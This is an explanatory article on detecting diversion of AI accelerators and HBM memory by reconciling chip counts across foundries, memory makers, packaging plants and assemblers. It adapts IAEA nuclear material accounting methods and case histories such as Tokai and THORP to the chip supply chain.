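# Cross-checking AI chip counts between supply-chain stages to detect diversion

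## What is counted, and what diversion means

Cross-checking chip counts can help show whether AI accelerators or their parts have gone missing between the factory and the user. An AI accelerator is a finished chip package for training or running AI models; Nvidia's data-centre processors are the best-known kind. Production is split among several firms. A foundry makes the processor silicon, a memory maker supplies the memory, a packaging plant joins the two, and a server assembler builds the result into a machine. Each firm records what it received, made, lost and shipped. An authority could collect and compare these records, and a discrepancy would give it a reason to investigate.

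Governments that want to control AI development tend to start with chips. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, but chips are physical goods, and Harack, Trager and colleagues argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* that this makes chips the easiest of AI's main inputs to put under controls that other states can verify. The United States already restricts exports of powerful accelerators to China and some other countries. Several groups of researchers want to go further, with international agreements that would limit the most dangerous AI work by tracking the hardware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares a registry of chips to nuclear safeguards, in which inspectors check accounts of uranium and plutonium against one another.

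### From wafer to data centre

The table follows one accelerator through production. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry, estimated the times for wafer test and packaging in the *Methodology* for its data on chip components. The other times are rough.

| Step | Who does it | What enters | What leaves | Rough time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Foundry, nearly always TSMC | Blank silicon wafers | Wafers covered in logic dies | About three months |
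| Wafer test and dicing | Foundry or a test firm | Finished wafers | Separate working dies, rejects | 1–4 weeks |
| Memory production | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Memory wafers | HBM stacks | Runs in parallel |
| Advanced packaging and final test | TSMC or an outside packaging firm | Dies, HBM stacks, base materials | Accelerators, rejects | About 8 weeks |
| Board and server assembly | Server assembler | Accelerators, processors, boards | Servers | Usually weeks |
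| Rack assembly | Server assembler | Servers, switches, cooling | Racks | Days to weeks |
| Sale and installation | Server builders, distributors, resellers | Servers or racks | Working machines in a data centre | Varies widely |

The unit of count changes several times along this route, which causes much of the difficulty. TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry that makes nearly all advanced AI chips according to Wccftech's *Demystifying the AI Chip Supply Chain*, counts in wafers. A die is one piece of silicon cut from a wafer, and a 12-inch wafer gives dozens of usable accelerator dies. Before the wafer is cut, or diced, testers probe each die electrically and mark the failures. Converting a wafer count into a count of good dies therefore requires the yield, which is the share of units entering a step that come out usable.

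High-bandwidth memory (HBM) comes from elsewhere and consists of stacked memory chips. Each stack sits beside the logic die in the same package, close enough to feed it data quickly. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* estimates that HBM accounts for about half the cost of making an AI chip. Advanced packaging joins the dies and the stacks on one base. TSMC's main process, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), sets them side by side on a thin sheet of silicon that carries the connections between them. The stacks must be on hand before packaging starts. Once the packaging plant has bonded everything together, nobody can easily remove a stack and use it in another accelerator, so the accelerator is the natural thing to count from this point on.

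After that, each unit contains more accelerators. According to its annual report for fiscal 2026, Nvidia sells a rack-sized system that links 72 Blackwell accelerators with 36 CPUs, so one missing rack means 72 missing accelerators.

Ownership and physical custody of chips follow different paths. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon design accelerators but outsource manufacturing, so a die on Nvidia's balance sheet may be in a TSMC packaging plant. The first buyer is usually not the user, either. Nvidia's direct customers include distributors and original design manufacturers (ODMs), which assemble servers for other companies. In its *Segment Information* for fiscal 2026, Nvidia estimates that 76% of its data-centre revenue from Taiwan-based customers ultimately came from customers in the United States and Europe. Using sales records to locate chips would therefore place many of them in the wrong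 country.

Delays between stages also make counts differ. Epoch AI assumes that finished wafers leave the foundry about ten weeks before the accelerator is sold, and that packaging, which uses up the memory, starts about eight weeks before the sale. If designers sold 100,000 accelerators in a quarter, with a ten-week lag the foundry would have finished the dies for about 77,000 of them in the previous quarter. Comparing dies and accelerators from the same quarter would therefore show a gap in any growing business, even without wrongdoing. Companies also hold large inventories between stages. In January 2026, Nvidia held $8.8 billion of half-finished goods and $8.8 billion of finished goods, valued at production cost.

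### Memory for 100 accelerators, and 90 declared

Suppose a packaging plant received enough memory for 100 accelerators last quarter and declares that it made and shipped 90. Each accelerator uses eight HBM stacks, so the plant took in 800 stacks, shipped 720 in finished products, and has to account for the other 80. Perhaps 40 are in the storeroom, and another 24 were scrapped in three packages that failed the final test. The remaining 16 stacks, enough for two accelerators, have no record.

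A materials balance puts the same reasoning in one line: opening stock plus receipts, minus shipments, recorded losses and closing stock. If the plant began the quarter with an empty storeroom, its balance is

0 + 800 − 720 − 24 − 40 = 16.

The balance should come to zero. Any remainder is the unexplained difference, which nuclear inspectors call material unaccounted for (MUF). The number eight, used to convert accelerators into stacks, is a conversion factor, meaning the number of units from one stage that go into one unit of the next. The plant is an accounting area, meaning a site or stage with a defined boundary for which the authority draws up one balance.

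Sixteen missing stacks do not prove theft, because a clerk may have miscounted the storeroom, or the stocktakers may have overlooked two half-built packages on the line. An inspector can use the balance to identify the shortfall and ask about it, and the plant then has to produce the stacks or paperwork that accounts for them.

The plant could make its own balance come to zero by reporting that it received only 784 stacks. But the memory maker, a separate firm, has reported shipping 800. To hide the gap, the plant would have to bring the memory maker into the scheme or invent some scrap, which would push its reported failure rate above that of earlier quarters. Cross-checking is useful here because a firm that controls all the records can always make them balance.

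These totals show that 16 stacks are missing, but not which 16. Item accounting, which tracks each object by its own identifier, could identify the missing stacks, but it would require a record for every object at every handover.

Real product lines are larger, so even a small percentage difference can be serious. Suppose a hypothetical accelerator has two logic dies and eight HBM stacks, and packaging plants declare 100,000 accelerators in a quarter. Those accelerators contain 200,000 dies and 800,000 stacks. An unexplained 1% difference in the stack count is 8,000 stacks, enough for 1,000 accelerators, or about fourteen of Nvidia's 72-processor racks.

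### Diversion and undeclared production

Diversion means the movement of declared chips or components to a user or use that the rules do not allow, so what counts as diversion changes when the rules do. On November 19, 2026, the United States began to require licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for companies that have a US headquarters or parent. The requirement comes from *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls. An unlicensed shipment to Kuala Lumpur that was allowed in early November could therefore be a violation later that month.

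The same rule restricts overseas data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies over a network. Such rentals may break the law, but no chips move, so the chip count will still balance. Chip counting also differs from "compute accounting", the term that *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) uses for a registry of how chips have been used.

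Three violations do involve chips or parts in the wrong place, and they leave traces in different accounts.

Undeclared production is the making of chips that never enter the declared accounts. Suppose a foundry secretly runs enough extra wafers for 10,000 accelerators of the invented kind, which need 80,000 HBM stacks. If a declared memory maker supplies the stacks, its shipments will exceed what the declared packaging plants received, and the surplus will point to unreported dies. If the memory and packaging are also off the books, the declared accounts will still balance and the method will find nothing. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, judge that covert foundries cannot make frontier AI chips today because such plants are too large and complex to build in secret, and they expect this to hold for some years. If so, unreported runs at known factories are the more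 immediate concern. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, propose that inspectors visit foundries to establish how many chips they make, which would help detect such runs.

Parts can also leave the declared chain before packaging, as loose dies or loose memory, for someone else to package. Huawei and other Chinese companies reportedly stockpiled 7 million Samsung HBM chips in the month before US restrictions on HBM took effect, according to AI Frontiers. This was not diversion, because they bought the chips before the restrictions applied, but it shows that companies will buy HBM separately from finished accelerators. Matching one stage against the next works best for detecting diverted components, because the missing parts show up as a shortage at the packaging plant or as a mismatch between one firm's shipments and the next firm's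 receipts.

The position is nearly reversed for finished chips or servers. If the dies and stacks became 100,000 accelerators, as the firms declared, and the plants shipped every one, all the production accounts come to zero. If a reseller then sends 2,000 of the accelerators to a buyer who is not allowed to have them some weeks later, only figures from further down the chain, from assemblers, distributors and data centres, could reveal it. Even those figures can be false, because an inspector who only counts boxes would also count fakes. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server builder Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) recounts the allegation that the scheme used non-working replica servers, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, to replace equipment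 that had already gone.

### Who would use the check

Export-control agencies could use cross-checking now, and their main concern is finished chips. BIS holds licence applications and export filings, but Avellar and Grunewald point out that these record cumulative shipments, not what is in a given building today. They consider tracing the paperwork for a random sample of chips from manufacturer to final facility, and rate the method's effectiveness as low because smugglers can forge documents. In their view, following every chip through the whole reseller network would not be feasible. Comparing totals by stage takes much less work upstream, where a handful of foundries, memory makers and packaging plants handle nearly everything, but it does little about the resellers, where the paperwork gets difficult.

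An agency can accept an imperfect check if it makes smuggling more expensive. A body policing an international agreement would have a harder job, because it would need to know how many accelerators exist, including any that a government had reasons to hide. Undeclared production would therefore matter far more to it. Scher and Thiergart suggest that such a body prioritise tracking chips and their supply chain over searching for secret data centres, partly because hidden sites may be hard to detect while the supply chain is narrow. The idea is common in the literature. Six of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include some tracking of chip production.

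As of December 2026, no authority appears to keep a full account across the stages. The governments of Taiwan and South Korea, where much of the fabrication and memory production takes place, may hold unpublished figures. The nearest public equivalent is a US requirement that covers one stage. Under BIS's *Reporting requirements for “front-end fabricators” producing “applicable advanced logic integrated circuits”* (2025), foundries tell BIS every quarter how many controlled chips they sold to each "authorized" designer, and they may leave out designers that BIS has already approved. Since April 13, 2026, a designer has counted as authorized only for the 180 days after applying for approval, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*. The November 2026 rule adds reports from exporters who use the exception for US-owned companies in the five newly restricted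 countries. BIS therefore receives some counts from foundries and some from exporters, but a full account would also need counts of the memory and packages in between.

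## How nuclear material accounting detects losses

Nuclear inspectors have compared accounts in this way for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks whether countries are keeping their civilian uranium and plutonium out of weapons. Plant operators keep records of their material, national authorities send the IAEA reports based on these records, and inspectors compare the reports with what they find at the plant. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary*, last revised in 2022, defines each part of the method.

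### Drawing up the balance

For each accounting area, which the IAEA calls a material balance area, it must be possible to determine how much material each transfer moves in or out, and how much is inside when a stocktake is due. An area can be a whole plant or part of one. A country can also ask for a special area around a commercially sensitive process step, so that inspectors can account for what enters and leaves without studying the step itself.

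Within each area the IAEA chooses key measurement points, where the material is in a form that can be measured. These include the inputs, outputs, stores and discarded waste. THORP, a reprocessing plant at Sellafield in Britain, recovered plutonium from used reactor fuel. This fuel is hard to measure because it is intensely radioactive and its plutonium is locked inside solid rods. Operators therefore cut up the fuel, dissolved it in nitric acid, spun out the solids and weighed the liquid in a 23-cubic-metre tank, according to Engineering X's *Towards a simpler and safer nuclear sector*. This was the plant's first proper measurement of what it had received.

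Between stocktakes the operator keeps a running total, the book inventory. At the end of the period, commonly a year, the operator empties the equipment as far as possible, measures everything on hand and lists it batch by batch. Inspectors arrive during this physical inventory taking or soon after, and check the list. The balance is then

MUF = PB + X − Y − PE

where MUF is the unexplained difference, PB is the physical inventory at the beginning, X is everything that came in or that the plant produced, Y is everything that went out, including measured waste and known losses, and PE is the physical inventory at the end. This is the same calculation as the one for the packaging plant with 16 missing HBM stacks. A negative result means that the plant appears to have gained material.

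The IAEA also compares what one plant records as shipped with what the next records as received. If one plant ships a drum labelled as holding 100 kg of uranium oxide and the next plant measures 95 kg, the shipper/receiver difference is 5 kg. Inspectors match shipments with receipts within and between countries, and send governments the results twice a year. Comparing a memory maker's shipments with a packaging plant's receipts would be the same check.

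The IAEA treats a gap differently depending on the material. Where an area holds only countable objects, such as complete fuel assemblies, material unaccounted for (MUF) should be exactly zero, and any other value points to a problem such as a bookkeeping mistake. In plants that handle powders, liquids or gases, the IAEA expects some MUF because no instrument is perfect and some material sticks to the equipment, so it checks whether measurement error could explain the amount.

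### How much, how soon and how surely

To decide which losses matter, the IAEA uses the significant quantity, the approximate amount of material that might be enough to make a nuclear bomb. It includes an allowance for waste during manufacture, so it differs from the critical mass. The deadline for detecting a loss depends on how long it would take to turn the material into metal bomb parts. The quantities and conversion times below come from the current IAEA glossary. The detection goals come from the 2001 edition, which allowed more time for detection in countries where the agency had concluded that there was no undeclared nuclear activity.

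| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Detection goal (2001) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from oxide | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium, unused | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from oxide | 1 month |
| Plutonium in used fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

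No check is certain, so the agency also uses two probabilities. The detection probability is the chance of catching a diversion of a given size, and the false-alarm probability is the chance of an alarm when no material is missing. The 2022 glossary lists 20%, 50% and 90% as the usual low, medium and high detection probabilities for planning inspections, while the 2001 edition listed only 20% and 90%. The 2022 glossary gives 1% as a typical false-alarm probability, compared with an older figure of 5% or less.

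These levels determine how many containers an inspector opens. With N containers in a store, the sample size is

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

where β is the acceptable chance of missing the diversion and D is the number of containers a thief would have to empty to get one significant quantity. Take a store of 1,000 cans with 2 kg of plutonium in each. A thief needs four cans, so an inspector who wants a 90% chance of picking at least one empty can has to check 438 of them. For a 50% chance, 160 are enough, and for 20%, 55. The formula assumes that the inspector will recognise a tampered can on sight or by measurement. That is reasonable for an empty can and less so for one missing a few grams.

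### Why the error grows with throughput

Measurement errors can be random or systematic. Random errors scatter results around the true value and partly cancel over many measurements. Systematic errors, such as those from a scale that always reads slightly low, shift every result in the same direction, so repeating the measurement does not reduce them.

Suppose a plant measures plutonium in 10 kg batches, with a random error of 1% per batch and a systematic error of 0.5%. Over 100 batches, or 1,000 kg, the random errors combine to about 1 kg, because they grow with the square root of the number of batches. The systematic error adds up in full, to 5 kg. Over 800 batches, the random part is still below 3 kg, but the systematic part reaches 40 kg, which is five times the 8 kg needed for a bomb. The total error has grown this much even though the percentage error has hardly changed.

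The IAEA expects the error in a whole material balance to have a standard deviation of about 0.2% at a uranium enrichment plant, 0.5% at a plant making plutonium fuel and 1% in plutonium reprocessing. Somewhat larger errors are therefore common. The figure is much higher for scrap stores (4%) and waste stores (25%).

In 1990 Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology worked out what a 1% error would mean for Rokkasho, a Japanese reprocessing plant designed to handle 800 tonnes of used fuel a year. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, recounts the analysis. Miller used a formula that the IAEA then applied to find the smallest loss its accounts could be expected to detect:

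E = 3.29 × δ × A

Here δ is the relative error and A is the amount of plutonium processed between stocktakes. The factor 3.29 is the sum of two margins of 1.645 standard deviations. Setting the alarm threshold 1.645 standard deviations above zero keeps false alarms to 5%, and a loss must be another 1.645 standard deviations above the threshold for the check to catch it 95% of the time. With one stocktake a year, Miller calculated that the smallest loss the check would catch that reliably was 246 kg, more than 30 significant quantities.

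The figures are consistent and imply a throughput of about 7,500 kg of plutonium a year, with a standard deviation of 75 kg in the annual balance. The alarm would therefore go off at a shortfall of about 123 kg. The annual balance would be almost no help in detecting a theft of 8 kg, which would raise the chance of an alarm only from 5% to about 6%.

More frequent stocktakes help, but not enough. If the same plant could take stock every month with the same 1% error, the detectable loss would fall to about 20 kg, which is still two and a half significant quantities. That is optimistic, since the plutonium in pipes and tanks is hard to measure while the plant is running. Twelve tests a year at a 5% false-alarm rate would also give the operator a nearly even chance of at least one false alarm. A good modern plant may do better than the IAEA's 1% figure, which goes back to operating experience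 from the 1970s, but a plant with a third of the error would still have a detectable annual loss of about 82 kg.

The IAEA later stopped using the formula as a standard, but that doesn't change the arithmetic. Lyman, who worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of plutonium reprocessing, suggests that dropping the formula may have hidden an embarrassing result.

### The shortfalls at Tokai

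Lyman describes three accounting problems at Tokai, a nuclear site north-east of Tokyo. One was at a plant that made plutonium fuel. Soon after the plant opened in 1988, powder began to collect in the gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets in which staff handle plutonium. The operator, PNC, worked with the US laboratory at Los Alamos to build a system for measuring this residue in place, but the readings were uncertain by about 15%. By 1994 the plutonium shortfall had reached about 69 kg. Even if all the missing plutonium was in the gloveboxes, a 15% error would be more than 10 kg, so the measurements could not rule out the loss of enough plutonium for a bomb.

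The IAEA wanted PNC to cut the gloveboxes open, and PNC resisted. The Nuclear Control Institute, a Washington group that had also published Miller's paper, made the dispute public in 1994. According to WISE, an anti-nuclear information service, Japanese officials admitted they had known of the problem since 1988 but insisted that they knew where the plutonium was and that inspectors had verified the amount of residue. PNC then shut the plant, spent $100 million removing, cleaning and replacing gloveboxes, and announced in November 1996 that the shortfall was below 10 kg. That is a large improvement, but 10 kg is still more than one significant quantity.

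Tokai also had a store of fuel scrap that reportedly held 100 to 150 kg of plutonium. Much of the scrap was too impure to measure well, with errors of 10% to 50%. With a 10% error, Miller's formula puts the smallest detectable loss from a 150 kg store at about 49 kg, enough for six bombs.

The largest gap was at the site's reprocessing plant, which had opened in 1977. In January 2003 Japan disclosed that the plant had measured 206 kg less plutonium over its lifetime than the reactors had supposedly sent it, a gap of nearly 3% of the total. A few months later officials explained most of it: 106 kg had gone out with liquid waste, 12 kg was stuck in the metal casings of the fuel, and 29 kg had decayed into another element, americium. That left 59 kg, about seven significant quantities. Lyman doubts that anyone could know these amounts so precisely, because plutonium in casings and waste is hard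 to measure. The doubt seems fair, because if the measurements are poor, attributing missing plutonium to casings or waste doesn't establish where it went.

### The leak at THORP

THORP lost plutonium by accident, which makes it a useful test of how quickly accounts reveal a real loss. A pipe feeding one of its accountancy tanks cracked, and dissolved fuel leaked onto the floor of a heavily shielded cell. The leak may have started as early as July 2004, and the pipe probably broke badly around January 15, 2005, according to the US Department of Energy.

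For fuel that the plant processed between mid-July and early August 2004, the shipper/receiver difference was 0.59%, outside the normal range of ±0.45%, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. Nobody treated it as significant, and the board of inquiry recognised it as a possible early warning only in hindsight. The plant's safeguards department noticed a clearly abnormal difference in March 2005, and staff found the broken pipe on April 20. By then about 83 cubic metres of liquid had escaped. Nuclear Engineering International's *Culture clubbed* puts the plutonium in it at about 160 kg and Lyman at 190 kg, or between 20 and 24 significant quantities.

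This is a poor result against a detection goal of one month. Euratom, the European nuclear authority responsible for safeguards at the plant, worked to the same goal and did not raise the alarm sooner. But several of the safety instruments that should have detected the leak were faulty, and World Nuclear News' *Thorp report calls for sustained excellence* credits the accounts with revealing it. Without the accounts, the liquid could have kept collecting for longer.

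The operator, BNFL, said afterwards that its accounting system was meant to produce overall balances, not to track material from day to day. But in 2001, staff from BNFL and Euratom had described "near real time" accounting at THORP as fully operational. In this kind of accounting, the operator updates the figures continually and closes the balance far more often than once a year. Either the system worked less well than they had claimed or nobody acted on its results. The August reading is probably the most instructive detail for someone designing a chip account, because it was a sign of trouble only slightly larger than the usual noise, and nobody followed it up for seven months.

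### What seals, cameras and inspections add

Someone can falsify a balance so that it comes to zero. If a thief empties a can and leaves the record unchanged, the books still list the can as full, and only an inspector who measures it will find the loss. An operator can also overstate the plutonium in the waste that left the plant, or borrow material from another plant while inspectors are visiting. The IAEA therefore combines accounting with physical checks.

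Once inspectors have measured a container, they can seal it and skip the measurement at the next visit if the seal is intact. Some seals are simple loops of wire with a unique number and pattern. Others have a battery and a fibre-optic loop, and log every opening. Cameras record while inspectors are away, and radiation detectors at doorways can detect nuclear material leaving. Inspectors measure the material again if a seal is broken or the video has a gap, since neither proves that anything is missing.

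Surprise inspections also help detect losses. Under one scheme for fuel factories, the operator files details of its receipts, stocks and shipments, often daily, in a secure electronic mailbox. Inspectors then arrive at short notice on random dates and compare the entries with the material on site. The operator has committed to its figures before it learns of the visit, so it cannot adjust them in response. Inspectors can also visit several plants at the same time, so that plants cannot borrow material from one another and present it twice. These methods would work for chips with little change. Simultaneous visits might suit server assemblers and data centres particularly well, since a truck can move a rack between buildings overnight.

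### What carries over to chips

Chips are much easier to account for than plutonium because people can count them. Most stages of the chip supply chain resemble the IAEA's areas for countable objects, where the balance should be exactly zero. People miscount and software loses records, but a recount can resolve a discrepancy, whereas weighing a plutonium solution again still leaves measurement error. The uncertainty in a chip count also need not grow in proportion to a factory's output.

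Sampling also works well with large numbers of similar objects. Suppose that data centres hold 100,000 accelerators and that smugglers have replaced 1,000 of them with fakes. By the IAEA's formula, an inspector needs to check only 230, chosen at random, for a 90% chance of finding at least one fake. The inspector must be able to reach any accelerator on the list and tell a real one from a fake. The alleged use of replica servers in the Super Micro case shows that telling them apart is not trivial, and the IAEA has long listed dummy fuel assemblies among the ways to hide a theft.

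Chips can also bear individual identifiers. Siegel, Steinbruner and Gallagher (2014), in *Comprehensive nuclear material accounting*, called for a worldwide system of unique numbers for nuclear items and for daily book inventories at every nuclear facility. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, examined 24 IAEA tools for possible use with AI. One was the itemised stock list, which would become a confidential inventory of the chips, memory and other hardware in a data centre. She rated its feasibility as low for now, because no international body has the power to demand such lists. This obstacle would matter less for a national export-control agency that can already compel companies to report.

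The comparison gets weaker where chips change form. Nuclear accountants can measure plutonium in grams whether it is in a solution, a powder or fuel pellets. Chip accountants have to count wafers, then dies, then accelerators, then servers, and they need a conversion factor at each step. Once a die is packaged, its identifier may also be unavailable unless someone recorded which package it went into.

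The conversion from wafers to good dies is the hardest to check, because no physical law fixes how many good dies a wafer yields. Yield depends on the design, the age of the process and how well the factory is running, and the foundry knows it far better than any inspector. Suppose a foundry prints 300,000 dies and 203,000 are good. Reporting only 200,000 understates the yield by one percentage point and leaves 3,000 good dies unreported, enough for 1,500 of the hypothetical two-die accelerators.

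The closest nuclear equivalent to a foundry is a reactor, where plutonium forms inside the fuel and the operator calculates the amount instead of weighing it. Tokai's 206 kg gap came from comparing such estimates with later measurements. Inspectors can measure the temperature and flow of a research reactor's cooling water, calculate how much heat the reactor has produced, and estimate whether it could have made undeclared plutonium. Foundries have no comparable measurement. Inspectors can count the wafers to find the maximum number of dies, but they have to get the yield from test records or by retesting the dies.

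Smuggled chips are also harder to detect than plutonium, which emits radiation that a detector at a gate can pick up. An accelerator in a suitcase looks much like any other electronics, so a chip plant would have to rely more on seals, cameras and bag searches.

The IAEA could settle on 8 kg of plutonium as the size of loss to detect because a bomb needs a certain minimum. Computing power has no such minimum, since 1,001 accelerators are only slightly more useful than 1,000, so an authority would have to choose the size of loss it cares about. The idea of conversion time applies more readily to chips. A thief can put a stolen server to work within days, about as long as it takes to make bomb parts from plutonium metal, but loose dies still need memory and about eight weeks of advanced packaging. Finished products therefore need the quickest checks.

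Plutonium-239 takes about 24,000 years to lose half its atoms, so a shortfall from 1977 is still a danger today. AI chips, by contrast, lose most of their value within years as faster ones replace them, so an old gap in a chip account eventually stops mattering much. This makes it easier to start an account now without first tracing every older chip. But an investigation as slow as the ones at Tokai could end after the missing chips had done most of their useful work.

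## Setting up the account: units, boundaries and records

An authority drawing up balances for chips first has to decide which products they cover. It needs a list of part numbers, because die size, and so the number of dies per wafer, varies by product. *OHGOOD*, a proposal for a body that would keep a register of AI chips, recommends starting with a broad list. Removing a chip from the register later is much easier than tracing chips already in circulation to add them. Companies also design products to fall outside definitions, as Nvidia did when it developed the H800 and H20 for China to get around US export controls.

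*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty that would halt the development of AI far more capable than people. It leaves the definition of an AI chip to an annex and notes that today's AI chips are easy to recognise by their large amount of HBM and their circuits for multiplying matrices.

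The authority should account for every HBM stack of a given type, whoever buys it. This rule is broader than the one for logic dies because a logic die fits only the products its designer planned for it, while the same type of HBM stack can go into accelerators from several companies. If the account covered only Nvidia's products, a packaging plant could explain missing stacks by saying that they went into AMD's.

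### Drawing the accounting areas

One company may need several accounting areas. TSMC, for example, both makes and packages dies. If the authority treated the whole company as one area, dies could move from the foundry to the packaging plant without anyone reporting how many. It is better to have one area for fabrication, where staff count wafers, a second for wafer test and dicing, where wafers become dies, and a third for packaging.

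The areas follow physical custody rather than ownership, so HBM stacks that a designer has bought belong in the balance of the packaging plant that holds them. A designer without a warehouse has no materials balance, but the authority can use its orders and sales as another count of the same goods. Shipments in transit belong to no area, so the authority lists them separately until they arrive.

### From 5,287 wafers to 100,000 accelerators

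The authority also has to set a unit of count for each area. The invented accelerator has two logic dies and eight HBM stacks. Suppose that packaging plants declare 100,000 finished accelerators in a quarter, that 97% of the packages they start pass the final test, and that all the parts in a failed package are lost. Suppose also that a wafer has room for 60 dies, of which 65% are usable. The authority can then work backwards from the finished accelerators to calculate the quantity at each earlier stage.

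| Stage | Unit | Calculation | Quantity in the quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final test | Accelerators | Declared | 100,000 |
| Packaging | Packages started | 100,000 ÷ 0.97 | 103,093 |
| Memory production | HBM stacks | 103,093 × 8 | 824,744 |
| Wafer test | Good dies | 103,093 × 2 | 206,186 |
| Fabrication | Wafers | 206,186 ÷ (60 × 0.65) | 5,287 |

Real yields change from month to month, so the authority would treat these as expected figures and compare them with the reported ones. Even at a 97% yield, the failed packages contain 24,744 stacks, and an account that left them out would show a 3% gap every quarter.

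The packaging plant needs one materials balance for dies and another for stacks, with conversion factors of two and eight for the accelerators it ships. If the plant has about eight weeks' worth of parts on the packaging line at any time, its figures might look like this:

| | Dies | HBM stacks |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock, including half-built packages | 125,000 | 500,000 |
| Receipts | 206,186 | 824,744 |
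| In accelerators shipped | 200,000 | 800,000 |
| In failed packages | 6,186 | 24,744 |
| Closing stock, including half-built packages | 125,000 | 500,000 |
| Unexplained difference | 0 | 0 |

The plant can record the 3,093 failed packages as losses only once they are gone. Under the draft treaty, broken AI chips count as working ones until its technical body has arranged for someone to certify their destruction, so the packages would stay in the closing stock until then.

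### Opening stock and reporting dates

Every balance needs a starting figure. For the production stages, this means counting stock at a limited number of factories and warehouses. Counting all the accelerators already in use would be far harder. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's estimate of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI attributed 15.7 million of these to particular companies, 1.12 million to China as a whole, and the rest to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. The data centres it had identified held only 15% of the total.

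The draft treaty would give governments 120 days to find every group of connected chips with more computing power than 16 H100s and move them all into declared facilities. Governments would have to register the chips' location, type and quantity, with serial numbers where available. That seems ambitious because many owners are unknown. An authority could start the production account before this census is finished, but the older chips would be missing from its records. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) points out that developers could exceed a limit on training without the regulator's knowledge by combining registered chips with older, unregistered ones.

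A plant that plans to divert parts has a reason to understate its opening stock. Suppose the packaging plant holds 500,000 HBM stacks but declares 492,000. It can then remove 8,000 stacks during the quarter, enough for 1,000 accelerators, and its balance will still come to zero. Inspectors therefore need to count the opening stock themselves, and they can compare their count with what memory makers shipped to the plant in earlier months. If the plant leaves the extra stacks in the storeroom, the closing count will be 8,000 too high, which also warrants investigation.

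A quarter is a reasonable reporting period. Foundries already report to BIS every quarter, and the draft treaty would have governments update their registers at least every 90 days. Monthly reports would reveal a loss sooner, but errors in counting unfinished packages would be larger relative to output. Each package spends eight weeks on the line, so about 60,000 are unfinished at any moment, while monthly output is about 33,000. Miscounting the unfinished packages by 1% would create an error of 600, or nearly 2% of the month's output.

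All firms need to close their books at the same moment. Even then, if a truck leaves a memory plant on June 30 and arrives on July 2, the memory maker will report a shipment in the second quarter and the packaging plant will report a receipt in the third. The authority can match the two if both firms record the dates and the shipment appears on a list of goods in transit.

### The records each firm keeps

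The table gives the minimum each firm would have to record. The designer's column differs from the others because the designer may never handle the goods.

| Record | Foundry | Memory maker | Packaging plant | Chip designer | Server assembler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receipts | Blank wafers | Memory wafers | Good dies, HBM stacks | Accelerators bought, customer returns | Accelerators |
| Starts | Wafers, by product | HBM stacks, by type | Packages, by product | Orders for wafers, stacks and packaging | Boards, servers and racks |
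| Good output | Dies that pass wafer test | Stacks that pass | Accelerators that pass final test | None | Working servers, with accelerators in each |
| Rejects | Scrapped wafers, failed dies | Failed stacks | Failed packages, damaged loose parts | Returned accelerators that fail testing | Failed accelerators |
| Stock | Wafers in process, finished wafers, loose dies | Stacks in process and finished | Loose parts, half-built packages, accelerators | Goods it owns, with the site that holds them | Accelerators, loose or installed |
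| Shipments | Good dies | HBM stacks | Accelerators | Accelerators sold | Servers or racks, with accelerators in each |
| Counterparty | Packaging plant, designer | Packaging plant, designer | Suppliers, designer, recipient | Suppliers, buyer | Supplier, buyer |
| Date | Start, test, shipment | Start, test, shipment | Receipt, start, test, shipment | Order, purchase, sale | Receipt, assembly, shipment |

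For every transfer, the sender reports the product, quantity, date and destination, and the receiver reports what arrived. The receiver should count the goods before seeing the sender's figure, because a count copied from the delivery note provides no independent check.

Scher and colleagues would also require 14 days' notice before any transfer of AI chips, and approval from the treaty's technical body. That might suit a data centre that moves equipment a few times a year. For a packaging plant that takes daily deliveries of memory, filing both records promptly after each delivery would be more practical.

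### Totals or individual chips

The authority could run the account on totals alone, using a few dozen figures from each site per quarter. Item accounting would require an identifier for each of the 206,186 dies, 824,744 stacks and 103,093 packages, or about 1.1 million entries. That is a small database. Most of the work would be reading the identifiers at every handover and getting separate companies to keep compatible records.

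If someone at a warehouse replaces 100 working accelerators with 100 failed ones, the total will stay the same, but an inspector who reads the identifiers will find the wrong chips. Identifiers also reveal copies. SC Magazine's *Detecting and reducing counterfeit chips* describes a check in which an equipment maker looks up each chip in the chipmaker's register and records which circuit board it goes on. If the same identifier comes up again, one of the two chips is probably a fake.

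Item accounting misses any chip that never entered the register, so if a foundry under-reports its good dies, only the totals might reveal it. It therefore makes sense to compare totals for everything, and to use identifiers for spot checks and for working out which goods are missing when the totals disagree.

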